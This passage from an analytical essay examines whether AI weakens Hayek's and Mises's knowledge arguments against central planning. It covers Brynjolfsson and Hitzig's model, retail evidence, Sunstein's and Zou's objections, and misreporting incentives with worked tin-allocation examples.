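$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if head office can process ten cafés, 2.4 if it can process fifty, and 1.2 if it can process all 100. A large increase in processing capacity could therefore justify central ownership even where coordination brings only modest gains.

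The mathematics is sound, but the model assumes that AI can make local knowledge transferable, which Hayek's defenders dispute. It also has no stage at which managers decide whether to share what they know. They would have a reason not to, since a manager whose knowledge is already in head office's database is easier to replace.

Knowledge can also move from head office to independent managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that if it becomes easy to copy, these managers may be able to do things that only a chain could do before. If an AI adviser with a chain's expertise raised α from 0.2 to 0.5, λ would have to exceed 2.5, so the 1.8 in the example would no longer be enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect central control to win where coordination matters a great deal.

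### Evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mainly from retailing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of US retailing has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown, mostly in sales rather than staff.

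These trends fit the model, but most of them began long before modern AI. Market share is also an indirect measure of who makes decisions. A chain can grow because it buys cheaply in bulk, while letting its store managers choose what to sell. The Mrs. Fields case is more direct evidence, though biscuits probably require less local knowledge than most goods. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a language model made every key decision for a small shop and failed to make a profit. That model was much older than today's, so its failure is not a good guide to what AI can do now.

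Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss what could keep decisions local. People may remain better at reading a customer's expression or handling rare cases with little data. Distance can also require local decisions. A Mars rover, for example, has to make some decisions itself because a signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach it. Competition and privacy laws can prevent firms from pooling assets or data, and people may insist on a human judge or pilot even if a machine would do better.

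They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy, but they grant that local decisions may work better during periods of turbulence or innovation. This concession is larger than it may seem, because Hayek thought adapting to change was the main economic problem.

### Sunstein on missing data

Sunstein (2024) argues in *The AI Calculation Debate* that AI faces much the same limits as human planners. Nobody could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, and Sunstein thinks AI could not have done so either. He attributes this to a lack of adequate data rather than randomness. Such outcomes depend on an enormous number of factors and on how people influence one another. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, Sunstein (2023) adds that people may conceal their preferences, that some shocks have no precedent, and that algorithms may lack local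 knowledge. His evidence includes the low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge.

Sunstein is not opposed to algorithms in general. In a talk described in Harvard Law School's *What AI's good at and what it's not*, he said that using them for bail decisions could reduce crime without increasing the number of people in jail. According to The Regulatory Review, he also concedes that a powerful AI with rich enough data might give accurate probability ranges even for complex systems.

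Probabilistic forecasts would be enough to plan much of an economy. A planner ordering insulin, for example, needs only a rough total for each region. Demand for new products is harder to predict. Sunstein gives the example of Connie Converse, a singer-songwriter who was almost unknown when she disappeared in 1974 and gained a following decades later, after a New York radio station played one of her songs. A planner in the 1970s would probably have overlooked her, but private record companies did too, so unpredictability alone is not a reason to prefer markets to planning.

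Markets may have an advantage because many people can back different guesses. If ten publishers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of backing a particular song, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. A single committee with the same judgement has only a 10 per cent chance. A planner could pay ten separate committees, but it would have to decide who sat on them and when to stop funding them. Private publishers could lose this advantage if they all relied on the same AI model, because their guesses would no longer be independent. Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, worried that a large share of humanity might end up getting its information from one model.

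### False reports and the choice of objective

Even if managers could describe everything they know, they might not do so honestly. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou (2025) accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, but warns that comprehensive planning would still face false reports and gamed metrics.

Suppose the tin board asks the workshops for their formulas and hands out the tin for free. If the second workshop claims that another kilo is worth £(110 − t) instead of £(90 − t), it gets 45 kilos instead of 35. The extra 10 kilos are worth £500 to the second workshop but would have been worth £600 to the first. The board calculates correctly from the figures it received, so better software would give the same answer.

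Charging for the tin removes the reason to exaggerate but may lead a large buyer to understate its needs. If the second workshop claims £(70 − t), the price that matches supply and demand falls from £55 to £45 and the workshop gets 25 kilos. It gives up tin worth £600 to it but pays £800 less. With thousands of small buyers, no single report would move the price much, so the incentive to understate would almost disappear.

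Economists have designed payment rules that make honesty the best choice in some circumstances. Under a Groves mechanism, each participant pays for the loss its report causes others. The workshop that exaggerated would then pay an extra £600 for tin worth £500 to it. But the rule assumes that everyone's benefits can be expressed in money, and workshops might still gain by coordinating their lies. Fernández Salguero also simulated false reporting and found that penalties made exaggeration unprofitable, but notes that the test covered only one pattern of lying, so it does not show that managers would do best by telling the truth.

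AI could check reports against delivery records, electricity use or camera footage. This would catch crude lies, but managers would probably adapt to the checks, as people in Kenya adapted to the phone-based scoring rules. Managers might also use AI to do this. A planner that watched every workplace closely enough to stop them would have a lot of power over the people who work there, which is another of Zou's concerns.

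Someone also has to choose the plan's objective. *AI and Economic Calculation* quotes Phelan's observation that in every AI task so far, a person has specified in advance which outcomes matter. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* takes the list of required products as given, which is reasonable in a paper about algorithms, but a government would have to decide whether scarce tin should go to medical equipment or food cans. In a market, the answer depends partly on what people can afford to pay, and many people would not accept that as the right objective either.

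Planners may also choose a terrible objective. Acemoglu points to the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible from the region. More accurate data and faster computers would not have prevented the famine, and might have made it worse.

### What the evidence can settle

Whether people can record tacit knowledge is partly an empirical question, and AI already lets them record more of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite systems that learned skilled workers' methods from transcripts and eye-tracking, including methods the workers could not easily have explained. But such systems can learn only from activity that leaves some record. Sometimes a planner can get the missing information by asking people, as in the Dutch survey, where respondents reported whether they intended to have children.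 A factory manager asking for more tin, however, has something to gain by lying, which those respondents did not.

A retailer could test the claim about tacit knowledge by letting an AI at headquarters order the stock for a random half of its shops, leaving managers in charge of ordering for the others, and comparing the results. The comparison would be most informative in weeks with a road closure or a local festival, when a manager is most likely to know something that is not yet in the sales data.

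It is harder to test whether preferences exist before people face a choice. Zou argues that economic knowledge often doesn't exist until people act. Someone may not know what they would pay for an umbrella until they are standing outside a shop in the rain. Online retailers predict purchases well enough to be useful, which suggests that many preferences are fairly stable. But their data come from choices people made at real prices, so this doesn't show that a planner could manage without such choices.

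A planner could still collect similar data by running shops and charging for consumer goods, and Mises never denied that a socialist state could have such money and exchange. The objection is therefore stronger for new products and machinery. If the state owns all the machines, nobody can make a profit by finding a better use for one, and the planner may never learn that it exists. Evidence on this is scarce because nobody can count missed discoveries.

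Large companies are the usual example of planning that works. Their success is good evidence that one organisation can manage an enormous amount of stock, but little evidence about planning in an economy with no outside prices and no rival to switch to. Mises had already answered such examples in 1920, describing state-run enterprises as an "oasis" in a society that still used money. Walmart can work out whether a new warehouse is worth building because other firms also bid for land, lorries and workers, so these have prices. Customers can also go elsewhere if Walmart plans badly, so the large companies that survive tend to be the ones whose planning worked.

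Researchers could come a little closer to testing Mises's argument by having two copies of the same AI system make a company's investment decisions, with only one copy able to see market prices. If both made equally good choices, the argument would look much weaker, provided the copy without prices could not infer them from the rest of its data.
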